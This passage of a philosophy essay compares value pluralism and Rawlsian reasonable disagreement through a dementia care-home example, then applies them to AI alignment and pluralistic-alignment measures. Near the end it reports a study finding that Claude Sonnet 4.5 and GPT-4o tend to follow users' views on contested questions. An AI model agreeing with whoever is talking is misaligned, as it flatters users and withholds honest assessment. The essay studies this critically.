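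Raz also argued that some relationships depend on refusing to make certain comparisons. In his view, a husband who would consider an offer of money to spend less time with his wife has misunderstood what the marriage is. This is plausible for money and marriage, but it gives little support to Raz's account of the care-home case, because a good daughter has to compare the options as well as she can.

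On Raz's account both options are eligible, so the daughter can pick either. She may keep her mother at home because she wants to, without claiming that it is better. The sequence from Monday to Friday is harder for this account to explain. Raz's defenders could say that she did nothing wrong on either day and had only changed her mind. Broome once took this view. He pointed out that intentions usually persist, so someone who had decided on Monday to keep her mother at home would probably still intend to do so on Friday. But this is weak protection against such a sequence, because people can reconsider.

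Chang objects that the daughter's wish to keep her mother at home can't play the role Raz gives it. If the wish is relevant to the choice, it should have counted when the daughter first compared the options, and if it is irrelevant, bringing it in later changes the question. In *Hard Choices*, Chang argues that where no comparison holds, a person can only "plump" for an option, which is not an exercise of reason. She thinks that people choose careers and homes as rational agents, and that those options must therefore be comparable in some way. Raz could answer that choosing an option is rational as long as no other option is better, and the small-improvement test doesn't rule that out.

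### A fourth relation

Chang's own explanation is parity, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. She describes it in terms of the difference in value between two options. If one option is better, the difference has a size and favours that option. If they are equal, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, the difference is not zero, but it favours neither. The sorbet and the pie are both delicious in very different ways, and their difference in tastiness is not zero, as it would be between the sorbet and itself. Chang thinks parity typically holds between options that are very different in kind but close in overall value.

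One of Chang's arguments that such options are still comparable starts with a home so badly run that it is clearly worse than staying. Suppose the home then improves in small steps, first adding a nurse, then better food, until it matches the one the daughter visited. Chang holds that a small change in one respect can't make two comparable options incomparable. If so, the home the daughter visited is still comparable with staying. Philosophers dispute whether this argument is sound. It resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, although removing enough grains obviously does.

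Parity leads to different advice. According to Chang, when the reasons that the facts provide are on a par, a person can create a further reason by committing herself to something. The daughter might commit herself to her mother's independence, which would give her most reason to keep her mother at home. But a commitment can't make it right to choose a clearly worse option, such as the badly run home. The daughter also doesn't have to commit, since Chang considers it rational to "drift" into an option instead, perhaps because it involves less paperwork.

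A commitment on Monday would give the daughter a reason to turn down the plain home on Friday. But Chang says people can withdraw a commitment, even in the next moment, and someone who drifted on Monday has no such reason. Broome adds that commitments may conflict, leaving a person with another choice of the same kind.

Elson, in his chapter of the same collection, questions whether willing can create reasons at all. Promising a friend ten pounds changes the facts, because there is now a promise to keep, but it is less clear how a silent commitment, which changes only the person's own attitude, could give her a new reason. He also doubts that continuing to deliberate after reasons seem to run out shows that people are creating new ones. He once kept comparing travel insurance policies after finding one that seemed the best, and then bought that policy. The extra search made him more confident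 that he wasn't making an expensive mistake.

The care-home case raises a further difficulty for commitment. The daughter was comparing the options by how well her mother's life would go, and her own commitment to independence doesn't obviously make life in the house any better for her mother. The commitment could give the daughter a reason to choose the house and accept the work that follows, such as fitting handrails and calling every evening. But that reason is about what the daughter will stand for, and it doesn't change how the options compare for her mother.

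## Rawls on reasonable disagreement between people

The fifty people who are sure that the mother should move into a care home may find the choice easy, and so may the fifty who are sure that she should stay. The two groups disagree with each other, but both can act on their own view while each family decides for itself. Suppose a legislature then proposes that anyone with dementia who falls twice in a month must move into a care home. If the law passes, the second group will have to follow the first group's view.

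In *Political Liberalism*, first published in 1993, Rawls (2005) asked what could justify using political power in this way among people who disagree about how to live. He was mainly interested in constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, such as which liberties a constitution should protect. Most decisions about care homes are too minor to count as either, but a law that removes people from their homes against their will affects a basic liberty.

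### Why free people keep disagreeing

Rawls used the term "comprehensive doctrine" for a view about what is valuable in life, what sort of person to be and how to treat family and friends. Catholicism and a utilitarianism that covers the whole of life are both examples. Most people instead hold a mixture of religious, moral and personal convictions that doesn't form a system. Rawls held that free institutions normally produce a variety of conflicting but reasonable doctrines, and he called this the fact of reasonable pluralism.

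Rawls did not expect better education or longer discussion to bring everyone to the same doctrine. In *Justice as Fairness* (1985), he traced the modern problem of disagreement to the Wars of Religion that followed the Reformation. He thought that only the oppressive use of state power could keep a whole society loyal to one doctrine, as the Inquisition did in medieval Europe. He thought the same of secular doctrines, so a society united around the moral philosophy of Kant or Mill would also need to punish dissent.

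People who reason freely about natural science tend to agree in the long run, so moral disagreement needs explaining. People may be defending their own interests, or many of them may be reasoning badly. Rawls thought both were common, but he wanted to know whether people would still disagree if neither were present.

### What "reasonable" means

To be reasonable in Rawls's sense, a person must be willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep them as long as others do. She must also accept the burdens of judgment, Rawls's term for the obstacles that lead careful and honest people to different conclusions, and that these limit what she may impose on others. A person can be rational without being reasonable. A landlord who doubles the rent of a tenant with nowhere else to go may be pursuing his own ends efficiently, but he isn't offering fair terms.

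Rawls's basic requirement for a reasonable doctrine is that it accepts constitutional democracy and the idea of legitimate law that goes with it. Popularity does not make a doctrine reasonable, so a majority that wants to make its religion compulsory is unreasonable however large it grows. A doctrine can also be reasonable without strong evidence. Someone who believes that her dead father watches over the family house can still offer her neighbours fair terms and leave them free to think otherwise. Erin Kelly and Lionel McPherson go further and say that justice may require citizens to acknowledge the claims of people whose views are plainly irrational. Althorpe (2019) discusses their view in *The Burden of Total Experience and Epistemic Abstinence*.

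Rawls listed six burdens of judgment:

1. *The evidence is conflicting and complex.* Two meteorologists study the same messy data, and one forecasts rain on Sunday while the other forecasts clear skies.
2. *People who agree about which considerations matter may disagree about their weight.* Two sisters both care about their mother's safety and her independence, but one thinks that safety matters more.
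3. *Concepts are vague and have hard cases.* The sisters agree that a person who can make her own decisions should choose where she lives. Their mother is lucid in the morning and confused by evening, and they disagree about whether she qualifies.
4. *People's whole experience of life shapes how they assess evidence and weigh values.* In Althorpe's example, someone who grew up in public housing gives priority to poverty, while someone who spent childhood weekends camping gives it to the environment. They accept the same statistics about both.
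5. *There are often different kinds of moral consideration on both sides, and an overall assessment is difficult.* A patient tells his doctor in confidence that he still drives although he has seizures. The doctor owes him confidentiality, but other people on the road are in danger.
6. *Any system of social institutions has room for only some values.* A country that closes its shops on Sundays protects a day that families can spend together, and gives up some of the freedom to work and trade.

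The last two entries concern conflicts between values. Rawls credited Berlin with the point about institutions, but whether this commits Rawls to value pluralism is a separate question.

Althorpe argues that the burden of experience explains several of the other burdens, because a person's past affects how she weighs considerations, interprets vague concepts and forms an overall judgment. This seems true of the sisters. One may have found a neighbour dead at the bottom of the stairs, and the other may have watched an uncle lose interest in life in a nursing home. More statistics about falls could bring their views closer without making them agree.

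### Certainty and restraint

People can accept the burdens of judgment without doubting their own views. Rawls wrote that political liberalism does not ask people to be "hesitant and uncertain, much less skeptical, about our own beliefs". A Catholic can believe that Catholicism is true and also see that a thoughtful person could reject it. Each of the hundred people can be just as certain about the mother. Unlike a torn daughter, who needs to know what to choose, they have already chosen and need to know what they may make others do.

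The political theorist Brian Barry thought this combination was unstable. If the obstacles to good judgment are serious enough to stop a person from imposing her belief, they seem serious enough to make her less sure of it. Thomas Nagel had suggested that beliefs need a stronger justification in public life than in private life. Raz objected that someone who thinks a belief is justified for her must suppose it would be justified for others too.

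Althorpe answers that much of the evidence for a person's deepest beliefs can't be passed on. A Jewish woman whose family suffered persecution during the Second World War may distrust any hint of paternalism in government. She can explain what she believes, but she can't give someone else the full experience behind it, so she can keep her belief without expecting others to share it. This explains well why people who disagree with her need not be at fault. It defends her confidence less well, because other people have had experiences that she can't fully appreciate either, and some of those might count against her belief.

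But restraint may not depend on doubt. A judge who privately heard a defendant confess may be certain of his guilt and still refuse to convict him on evidence the court can't examine, because of what she owes him. Citizens might similarly owe each other a justification that doesn't depend on beliefs only some of them hold.

Two further criticisms concern how much the burdens can establish. *Public Reason*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, asks whether someone who accepts them must also be tolerant. A believer might accept that unbelievers reason carefully and still think that saving their souls justifies force. *The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism* argues that the burdens support liberal principles only if combined with fallibilism, the idea that people should treat their own view of the good as possibly wrong and open to revision. Many religious people reject that idea, so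 political liberalism would then become one more controversial doctrine. Charles Larmore, a political philosopher close to Rawls, holds that the modest notion of reasonable disagreement is enough.

The burdens of judgment alone do not rule out the believer's use of force. Rawls also needs the premise that citizens are free and equal and owe each other fair terms of cooperation. That is a substantial moral premise, but a believer can accept it without admitting that his religion might be false.

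### From legitimate power to public reason

Rawls's answer begins with political power, which the state uses to enforce its laws and which, in a democracy, belongs to all citizens together. Most people enter their society by birth and leave it only by death, so they can't leave if they object to its laws, as they could leave a club. Rawls concluded that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, can reasonably be expected to endorse.

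Gerald Gaus, in *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, reconstructs the rest of the argument in steps that can be shortened as follows:

1. Political power is legitimate only if all free and equal citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse the essentials of the constitution.
2. Citizens hold conflicting comprehensive doctrines that are all reasonable.
3. Nobody can reasonably expect a citizen to endorse a doctrine that contradicts her own reasonable doctrine, or a constitution whose justification depends on it.
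4. For every reasonable doctrine, some citizen holds another reasonable doctrine that contradicts it.
5. So no constitution whose justification depends on a particular comprehensive doctrine is legitimate.
6. But there is a political conception that contradicts no reasonable doctrine, and a constitution can depend on that.

A political conception is an account of justice for a society's main institutions only. It doesn't cover what makes a life good or whether God exists. Rawls built it from ideas in the public culture of democracies, such as the idea of society as fair cooperation between free and equal people. Justice as fairness, the theory that made him famous, is one such conception.

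People with different doctrines can then reach an overlapping consensus, in which each accepts the same political conception for her own moral reasons and need not accept the others' reasons. A Catholic may support freedom of conscience because she believes God wants faith to be free, a follower of Kant out of respect for autonomy, and a follower of Mill because he thinks people learn from experiments in living.

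An overlapping consensus is different from a truce. In *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), Rawls argued that a settlement based only on self-interest or group interest depends on a lucky combination of circumstances. If two churches tolerate each other only because neither can win, the larger one has no reason to continue once it can win. Some readers suspected that an overlapping consensus was also just a bargain between existing powers. Rawls replied in *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus* (1989) that he first worked out a conception of justice he thought he could defend, and then asked whether people with different doctrines could support it, rather than seeking a midpoint between existing doctrines. He admitted that nothing guarantees people will support it.

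The last part of the answer is public reason, which governs how officials justify decisions about constitutional essentials and basic justice. Judges, legislators, members of the executive and candidates for office should give reasons for these decisions that they sincerely think other citizens, as free and equal, could reasonably accept. The requirement is strictest for judges. Ordinary citizens should vote as if they were legislators and hold officials to the same standard. Rawls called this a duty of civility and said it was a moral duty because a legal one would violate freedom of speech. Public reason does not apply to universities, churches, newspapers or conversations at home. Officials may also appeal to religion or philosophy in public debate, as long as they in due course offer political reasons that are sufficient by themselves.

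In the debate about the care-home law, a legislator could argue that the state should protect people who can no longer judge danger. Her opponent could reply that a citizen still has the right to live where she chooses after a diagnosis. Under public reason, neither could rely only on a scripture that commands children to obey their parents, or on a philosophy in which a life without independence is worthless. Public reason rules out some arguments about the law but doesn't determine whether it should pass. Rawls expected such disagreements to end in a vote, and he regarded the result as legitimate if those who voted had sincerely followed public reason.

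### Who counts as reasonable

Rawls's argument can seem circular. He defines reasonable doctrines as those that accept constitutional democracy, then claims that all reasonable doctrines can support a democratic constitution. If this consensus follows from the definition alone, we learn nothing from it about actual people.

The conclusion is less trivial than that, because people who accept democracy can still disagree about a great deal. It was not obvious that people who disagree about God, sex and death could all have moral reasons to support the same basic liberties. Rawls thought that Catholicism had been able to support them since the Second Vatican Council in the 1960s, and that much of Protestantism, Judaism and Islam could too. A historian could show that he was wrong about any of these. But the definition limits whom he can persuade. He said that political liberalism does not engage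 people who want to embody the whole truth in politics. They keep their basic rights in his theory, but their objections don't make a constitution illegitimate.

Cyrenne (2004), in *Should Political Liberals Uphold Universal Values?*, reports two opposing criticisms of this boundary. Some critics say that political liberals exclude too much, especially religious argument, while others say that they permit too much because they lack the moral resources to criticise oppressive practices.

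Michael Sandel (1994), in a review also titled *Political Liberalism*, used the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas to press the complaint about moral resources. Douglas wanted the national government to set aside whether slavery was wrong and let each territory decide. Sandel asked how a political liberal could oppose slavery without relying on some comprehensive moral view. Rawls's defenders can answer that slavery denies people the free and equal citizenship on which his theory depends, and that Rawls never recommended agreement at any price. This is a good answer, but it shows that a political conception is not morally neutral. It also leaves a difficulty, because many Americans in 1858 did not believe that Black people were their equals. A theory that draws its ideas from the public culture needs some basis for choosing Lincoln's interpretation of that culture over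 Douglas's.

### Disagreement about justice itself

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), objected that people disagree about justice as seriously and honestly as they do about religion. They disagree about abortion, taxation, punishment and the limits of free speech. The burdens of judgment explain these disagreements equally well, since the evidence is complex, the concepts are vague and people's experiences differ. If reasonable disagreement is a reason to keep religion out of the constitution, it also seems to be a reason to keep out any particular theory of justice. Waldron proposed giving each person an equal vote, and he opposed letting courts overrule elected legislatures on questions of rights.

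Gaus raises a similar objection to the final step of his reconstruction. If a political conception must contradict no reasonable citizen's beliefs, very little will qualify, and what does will be highly abstract. Rawls sometimes suggests requiring only that the consensus include the reasonable doctrines likely to last and attract a sizeable following. But then the belief that God exists might also qualify in the United States, where people with many different doctrines share it. Gaus argues that people reasonably disagree about most political questions, leaving so little common ground that Rawls has to let citizens appeal to their comprehensive doctrines when they justify using state power against one another.

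Rawls conceded much of this. In a July 1998 letter to his editor, he wrote that *Political Liberalism* is about a family of reasonable liberal conceptions of justice, and that justice as fairness has only a minor role as one of them. Citizens can therefore disagree about justice and still satisfy public reason. A defender of Rawls can add that disagreements about justice often start from shared values. Two people who disagree about the care-home law may both appeal to equal liberty and to the protection of vulnerable people, while a Catholic and an atheist who disagree about salvation have no comparable starting point.

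That reply works for the care-home law but less well for abortion, where people disagree about who is entitled to protection. Waldron's view also has a problem, because people disagree about who should vote, how to count the votes and which questions a majority may decide, and they can't settle all of that by voting. Both philosophers need some terms that hold before everyone has agreed to them. Rawls includes a set of basic liberties in those terms, while Waldron leaves more to the majority.

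### Gabriel's argument about AI

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, brought this argument into AI alignment. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) considers a plan to discover the true moral theory, perhaps with the help of advanced AI, and build it into machines. Gabriel doubts that any current theory is the whole truth, since the main Western candidates have strongly counterintuitive implications in some cases or leave too much undetermined. But his central objection would apply even if developers were highly confident they had found the true theory. People hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value, so the developers probably couldn't persuade everyone by evidence and reason alone. Building the theory into a powerful system would impose it on people who reject it, which Gabriel thinks could ultimately lead to domination.

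The argument depends on the claim that the people who reject the theory are reasonable. Failing to persuade someone doesn't by itself make it wrong to overrule him. Engineers, for example, design navigation systems without consulting people who think the earth is flat. Berger (2015), in *Genuine Value Pluralism and the Foundations of Liberalism*, argues that nobody treats lasting disagreement about the causes of climate change as a reason to stop seeking the truth or to ignore it in making policy, so it is puzzling that moral truth should be different. Gabriel can give Rawls's answer, that citizens who reject a moral theory may be reasoning well and still have an equal claim to decide how they live together, but anyone who finds that answer unconvincing for the state will also find it unconvincing for AI.

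Developers couldn't avoid the problem by admitting that they were unsure which moral theory is right. Some philosophers recommend a "parliamentary model", in which a person assigns a probability to each moral theory and gives the more probable theories more influence over her choice. This may help her decide, but it doesn't give her decision any authority over other people. Gabriel points out that they may reasonably assign different probabilities, and she would still have to convince them of hers.

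He therefore looks for principles that people with different beliefs could regard as fair, instead of the true theory. One possibility is an overlapping consensus on human rights. Some people support these rights because they think life is sacred, others because they see a contract between citizens and the state, and others because they think rights promote welfare. Agreement is widest on rights against harm, but those give an AI system little guidance about what goals to pursue. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support.

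Gabriel also looks for consensus in existing ethics codes for AI. Anna Jobin and colleagues compared 84 such documents in 2019 and found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but interpreted these principles very differently. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Gabriel thinks talk of a consensus may be premature. Waldron's objection also applies here, because people who all want AI to be "fair" may disagree about whether fairness covers only how a system makes decisions or also who gains and loses from them.

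Another approach uses Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel suggests that people in this position would want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, to remain open to human control. They might also insist that it bring the greatest benefit to the worst off. The remaining approach is to combine people's actual views, or to have people discuss and vote on principles. Gabriel cites Waldron's argument for voting, which is that majority rule lets more people live by rules they have endorsed.

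All three approaches come from theories about the state, as Gabriel acknowledges, but not all AI systems resemble a state. If a health service used a system to decide which people with dementia must leave their homes, the service would be exercising the kind of power that Rawls wanted citizens to justify to each other. A daughter who asks a chatbot for advice about her mother can ignore the answer or ask another chatbot, and Rawls did not apply public reason to advice between friends or to newspapers. An assistant that most of a country consults about such decisions is harder to classify. It doesn't force anyone to do anything, but if it favoured care homes, the fifty people who want the mother to stay could reasonably ask who had decided that it should.

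## Whether either kind of pluralism implies the other

Rawls's reasonable pluralism concerns people's doctrines, while Berlin's value pluralism concerns goods, but the two are easy to confuse. The terminology adds to the confusion. As Mason notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, political pluralism, which concerns how far governments may restrict people who live by different value systems, is often called value pluralism too.

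Larmore (1994), in *Pluralism and Reasonable Disagreement*, called Rawls's use of the word misleading and argued that liberals should keep the two ideas apart. His argument has five steps:

1. Value pluralism is a doctrine about what is good, and it is true or false whatever people believe.
2. Reasonable disagreement is a fact about people. When they reason freely and in good faith about how to live, they tend to reach different conclusions.
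3. Value pluralism is itself one of the things that reasonable people disagree about.
4. Political principles are coercive, so they should be justifiable to everyone they bind.
5. Liberal political principles should therefore not rest on value pluralism.

The first three steps are enough to show that someone can accept reasonable disagreement without accepting value pluralism. A Catholic philosopher, for example, might believe that everything good is good only as a path to God. She has read Berlin and thinks he reasoned carefully but was wrong. She therefore accepts that people can reasonably disagree about value pluralism, though she rejects it herself.

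Step 3 would be false of the weaker view that several goods matter in everyday choices, because almost everyone accepts that view. It is plausible for the stronger claim that these goods do not reduce to one, since the dispute between Stocker and Hurka over regret ended in an impasse. In *Value Pluralism and Its Critics* (2009), the American political theorist William Galston, one of value pluralism's main defenders, answers a series of philosophical objections at length, which suggests that not every careful reader agrees with him.

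Larmore later used the same form of argument against basing liberalism on individualism. Locke, Kant and Mill had defended liberal politics as part of an individualist view of life, in which people should be ready to revise any way of life they inherit. Critics influenced by Romanticism replied that some goods, such as belonging to a tradition, are open only to people who don't regard their membership as a choice. In *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism*, Larmore (1999) concluded that reasonable people disagree about individualism and that liberalism should stop depending on it. Anyone who accepts this argument has the same reason not to base liberalism on Berlin's pluralism.

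### Four families

The Catholic philosopher shows that a person can accept one idea and reject the other. Four invented families make it easier to see whether the conditions themselves can occur separately. In each family, two siblings must decide where their mother, who has dementia, should live.

| | The siblings agree | The siblings disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither is in conflict** | The only home nearby is dangerous and locks its doors, so safety and independence both favour staying. | One thinks only pleasure matters and chooses the home. The other thinks only self-direction matters and chooses staying. |
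| **Both are in conflict** | Both care about safety and independence, weigh them alike and reach the same verdict. | Both care about safety and independence, but one gives safety more weight. |

Reasonable disagreement does not entail value pluralism. The siblings who each believe in a single good both find the choice easy, but they disagree. The brother expects his mother to enjoy the company in the home, while his sister thinks that nothing in a life run by other people is worth having. At most one of them has the right theory of value. If the brother does, monism is true. His sister may still have thought about the question as carefully as he did, and their disagreement would then be reasonable in Larmore's sense, which requires only that people use their general capacities of reason freely and in good faith. (Rawls would also require that neither try to force their theory on others.)

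Larmore, like Rawls, starts from the wars of religion, which are a larger example. A Catholic and a Calvinist could agree that salvation matters more than anything else and still disagree about how God grants it.

The siblings who weigh both goods alike are a counterexample in the other direction, but only if they don't share a complete ranking of goods. On Galston's definition, which he takes partly from Larmore, a theory is pluralist only if it neither reduces goods to a single measure nor puts them all in a comprehensive order. The siblings can agree without such an order if they reach the same verdict in each case, including, in some cases, that neither option is better. If that is their verdict about their mother, one may pick the home and the other the house without either thinking the other has made a mistake. The hundred torn people, whose votes split evenly, may likewise not disagree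 about anything.

Johannsen (2021) writes in *Species of Pluralism in Political Philosophy* that the political theorist George Crowder once claimed that value pluralism is sufficient for reasonable pluralism. The two siblings are a counterexample. Crowder's claim would be much more plausible if he added conditions, such as free institutions and a population whose members have led very different lives. But it would then be a claim about what tends to cause disagreement, which is weaker than entailment.

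### How conflict within people can divide them

The siblings who give safety different weights disagree because of a conflict that each of them also feels. On the invented scores used earlier, a sister who gives safety a weight of 0.6 prefers the plain home to staying, while a brother who gives it 0.4 prefers staying. They agree on every fact about both places. If no common measure shows which weight is correct, neither can use what they both accept to prove the other wrong, and each may rely on past experience.

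Galston and Crowder find this pattern in Rawls's own list of the burdens of judgment. Bourke (2011) reports in *The Politics of Incommensurability* that both point to the entries about moral considerations on both sides of a question and about the need to choose among cherished values. Galston adds the entry about people who agree on which considerations matter but disagree on their weight. He doubts that Rawls could regard moral disagreement as inevitable among reasonable, free people "unless we accept some version of value pluralism".

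Bourke finds this reading of Rawls plausible, but calls the inference a non sequitur. Even if Rawls's explanation did rely on value pluralism, disagreement could have other explanations. Humans may be unable to know what the good life is, or careful people may make mistakes. Modern cities also bring together groups with very different backgrounds, and free discussion among them may not produce agreement. Bourke also mentions emotion, self-interest and partiality, but these are weaker alternatives because Rawls had already set bias and self-interest aside when he asked why disagreement would remain.

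Larmore explains disagreement without mentioning plural goods. He suggests that the modern division of labour gives people very different lives, and that liberal toleration multiplies the differences. Natural scientists may agree more often because they restrict themselves to controlled experiment and measurement, methods suited to producing agreement. On this account, reasoning about hard questions normally leads to disagreement, and the agreement among scientists is the exception. Larmore admits that any such explanation is speculative.

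Galston's inference has a further gap. The brother and sister disagree because both care about two goods and have no agreed way to weigh them. They could still disagree if monism were true and both goods mattered only because they made their mother happy, as long as nobody could measure how happy each would make her. So conflict within a person's values can cause disagreement between people whether or not value pluralism is true.

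Johannsen argues that value pluralism is nevertheless part of the best explanation of reasonable pluralism. A pluralist can support him by arguing that if there were one right exchange rate between safety and independence, we might expect careful people to correct one another and gradually move closer to it through long discussion, but they don't. This argument has some force, but a monist can reply that happiness over a whole life is very hard to measure, and that a question can have an answer even if it stays open for centuries. Johannsen notes that Larmore himself has tentatively conceded that value pluralism may help explain reasonable disagreement.

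Conflict among shared goods therefore probably explains much of people's disagreement about cases like the care home. It explains much less of the disagreement between religions. Christians and Muslims both value charity and justice, as Bourke points out, and their disputes more often concern the authority of scripture, the nature of God or the practices he requires. It also doesn't explain the disagreement between the siblings who each believe in a single good, since neither gives any weight to what the other cares about.

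### Whether plural goods justify toleration

Galston also wants value pluralism to justify a political order. In Bourke's account, he starts from the claim that every way of life selects some goods from a much wider range and ranks them. Above a minimum standard of decency, he argues, no ranking is uniquely rational, so nobody can give everyone a binding reason to accept one. He concludes that a state has no rational basis for a restriction whose defence assumes one correct ranking, and that it should accommodate diverse ways of life as far as is feasible, as long as people are free to leave their communities.

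In *Value Pluralism Does Not Support Liberalism*, a comment on Galston, Richard Arneson (2009) denies that value pluralism creates any presumption in favour of letting people live as they choose. Galston had worried about how to limit that presumption so that a political community could survive, but Arneson thinks there is nothing to limit. He allows that there is a separate question about what would happen if most people came to believe that value pluralism entitled them to live by their own values, but that question is empirical, and philosophical argument can't answer it.

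Arneson's conclusion seems right when applied to the law that would move people with dementia into care homes after two falls. A legislator can agree with Galston that no ranking of safety and independence is uniquely rational, and still say that the state needs some policy and that she has chosen safety. Galston's argument doesn't refute her position, because she hasn't claimed that her ranking is the only correct one. Her opponents have to show that liberty comes before safety here, and they can't derive that from value pluralism alone. Bourke calls this the priority problem. He thinks it defeats Berlin's, Galston's and Crowder's arguments for liberalism, but that a less direct argument can support basic rights and democracy.

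Bourke also objects to the step from goods to ways of life. A daughter who must choose between safety and independence this winter doesn't have to rank them for life. If goods can't be ranked in general, that looks like a reason to criticise every general ranking, but Galston takes it as a reason to respect them all. Much of what distinguishes cultures, such as food and dress, isn't a ranking of goods anyway.

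Crowder reaches toleration differently, arguing that pluralists must endorse all genuine goods equally and therefore have a duty to promote as many as possible, which requires a diverse society. But "equally" seems to presuppose a common measure that pluralists reject, and Bourke adds that people can see that justice matters more than a nice meal without denying that some goods are incommensurable. Crowder has better support in Bernard Williams's remark that a society which recognises only one value neglects many others. This is a good objection to a society devoted entirely to war, but it doesn't show that a society with room for twelve goods is better than one with room for ten, because that depends on which goods they are. Crowder relies more on a different argument, that people who face plural goods need personal autonomy to choose well among them.

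Opponents of the care-home law need a premise about how the state may treat people, and Larmore supplies one. He thinks the moral core of liberalism is respect for persons, which requires reasonable agreement on political principles. With that premise, disagreement about safety and independence becomes a reason for the state to hold back, whether the disagreement comes from plural goods, limited evidence or different childhoods.

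People may reasonably disagree about respect for persons too, so a critic can turn Larmore's argument against him. Dyzenhaus (1998), in *Charles Larmore, The Morals of Modernity*, presents a version of this objection as a dilemma. If respect for persons has enough content to guide politics, it is a comprehensive moral position like the ones Larmore wants to leave out, and if it has less content, it no longer constrains anything. Larmore answers that the commitment to respect comes before the search for agreement, since without it there would be no reason to care whether people agree. This explains why he treats respect differently from value pluralism, but it won't persuade someone who doesn't share the commitment.

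Berger disagrees and argues that political disagreement makes proper sense only if values are plural. His view is attractive because, if safety and independence are both real goods, the fifty people who favour the care home and the fifty who favour staying are each right about something, and neither group is like people who deny the causes of climate change. But only people who already accept value pluralism can reason this way. The brother who thinks pleasure is the only good must think that his sister is wrong about what matters, and he still needs a reason not to overrule her.

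Disagreement does little to justify value pluralism either. If it did, the quarrel between Catholics and Calvinists would be evidence for several true paths to salvation. In correspondence that Dyzenhaus quotes, Larmore wrote that reasonable disagreement does not count against the objectivity of moral convictions. The people who disagree might be responding to different real goods, or one side might be right.

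### Solving one problem and keeping the other

Since neither condition entails the other, a society can have both and resolve only one. Suppose the legislature drops the care-home law and lets each family decide. Citizens who rank safety and independence differently now have a fair way to live together on this subject, because they no longer have to live by one another's rankings. But a daughter who cares about both safety and independence is still as torn between them as she was before.

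Now suppose a counsellor talks with each of the hundred torn people until each reaches a settled view. If fifty settle on the care home and fifty on staying, the counsellor has created two opposed camps. This may do no harm as long as each person decides only for her own mother. But if they need one rule for everybody, they will now have to find a procedure that the losing side can accept as fair.

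If all hundred people used the same weights, their disagreement would end, but the conflict within each of them would remain. With a weight of 0.6 on safety, they would all choose the plain home over staying, and nobody could complain that other people had overruled her. Each daughter would still be giving up some of her mother's independence and would have reason to make up for it where she could.

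## Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism tested on both problems

A system that answers questions about care homes will get them from daughters who are torn as well as from people who are sure of their view. Many researchers who want to serve both start from the definitions of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2024. Each definition concerns a model M that receives a query x and gives a response y. Here the query is whether the mother with dementia should move, and the shortest responses are "she should move" and "she should stay". The definitions don't include the reasons people's answers differ, so they apply in the same way to the hundred torn people and to the two opposed groups of fifty.

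These people need different things from an answer. Someone who is sure the mother should stay can expect the system to state her view fairly and not treat it as an error. A torn daughter already accepts the reasons on both sides. She needs to see what her mother would lose with each choice, and she may not want a system to decide for her.

### Matching how often people give each answer

A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population G if it is as likely as G to give each response:

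P(M answers x with y) = the share of G that answers x with y

A model that recommends the care home in half of its conversations satisfies this for both populations, while one that always recommends it fails for both. If the two verdicts are the only possible responses, no model can pass for one population and fail for the other. If people answered in their own words, many of those who are torn would probably write that they couldn't decide, so the two distributions would differ. The definition allows for such responses, but Sorensen and colleagues point out that for many open-ended questions there may be no data on how often people give each answer.

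"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" recommends distributional pluralism mainly for simulating a population, for example to try out a survey before giving it to real people. A model that gives each answer half the time simulates either population equally well, but it gives poor advice because each daughter gets a single answer, chosen at random. If she is sure of her view, she has an even chance of hearing the opposite. If she is torn, a bare verdict reflects only one of the two goods she cares about.

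Sorensen and colleagues measure how far a model's answers are from a population's with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each of the two distributions with their average. The distance is 0 when the distributions match and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they have no answer in common. If a population splits 50 to 50 on the care home, a model that recommends it 70% of the time is at a distance of 0.17, and one that always recommends it is at 0.56.

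In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues compared several models before and after alignment training, using multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys. After training, the distance between the answers of Meta's LLaMA2 13B and those of American respondents had grown from 0.37 to 0.53, and the distance from Japanese respondents' answers had grown from 0.40 to 0.55. Google's Gemma 7B moved about as far, while GPT-3's distance from the American answers hardly changed. The American and Japanese answers were only 0.26 apart, so even before alignment training, LLaMA2's answers were further from the Americans' than the Japanese respondents' were. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model first learns to produce text in roughly the proportions in which people write it, and that alignment training doesn't aim for this. The models they tested are now several generations old, and they called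 their evidence an initial indication.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, examined what such models lose. They asked Llama 2 7B and its chat version 434 short questions on controversial topics, five times each, and had GPT-4 classify every answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The original model mostly answered yes or no. The chat version presented both sides far more often, took the same stance more consistently, and wrote answers about eleven times as long. On a second set of 50 open-ended questions, the chat version left out mostly unhelpful content. The researchers concluded that alignment training had reduced distributional pluralism and increased Overton pluralism.

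If that is right, part of the loss found in 2024 is a change in how models present different views. The change doesn't help someone simulating a survey, but a daughter who wants advice is better off with both sides than with one chosen at random. Presenting both sides isn't always an improvement, though. One of the 434 questions, for example, is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and it doesn't have two reasonable sides.

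A system can also match a population's distribution by agreeing with whoever is talking. It would recommend the care home to the fifty people who favour it and the house to the other fifty. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that such a system looks pluralistic only in the aggregate, because no individual user sees a different view. In a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on contested questions, they found that both models tended to follow the user's view and rarely changed position for a good reason. Their argument applies even more strongly to a torn daughter. The system will talk about safety if she begins with her mother's last fall, and about independence if she begins with the garden her mother loves.

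### Steering to a value, a group or a profile

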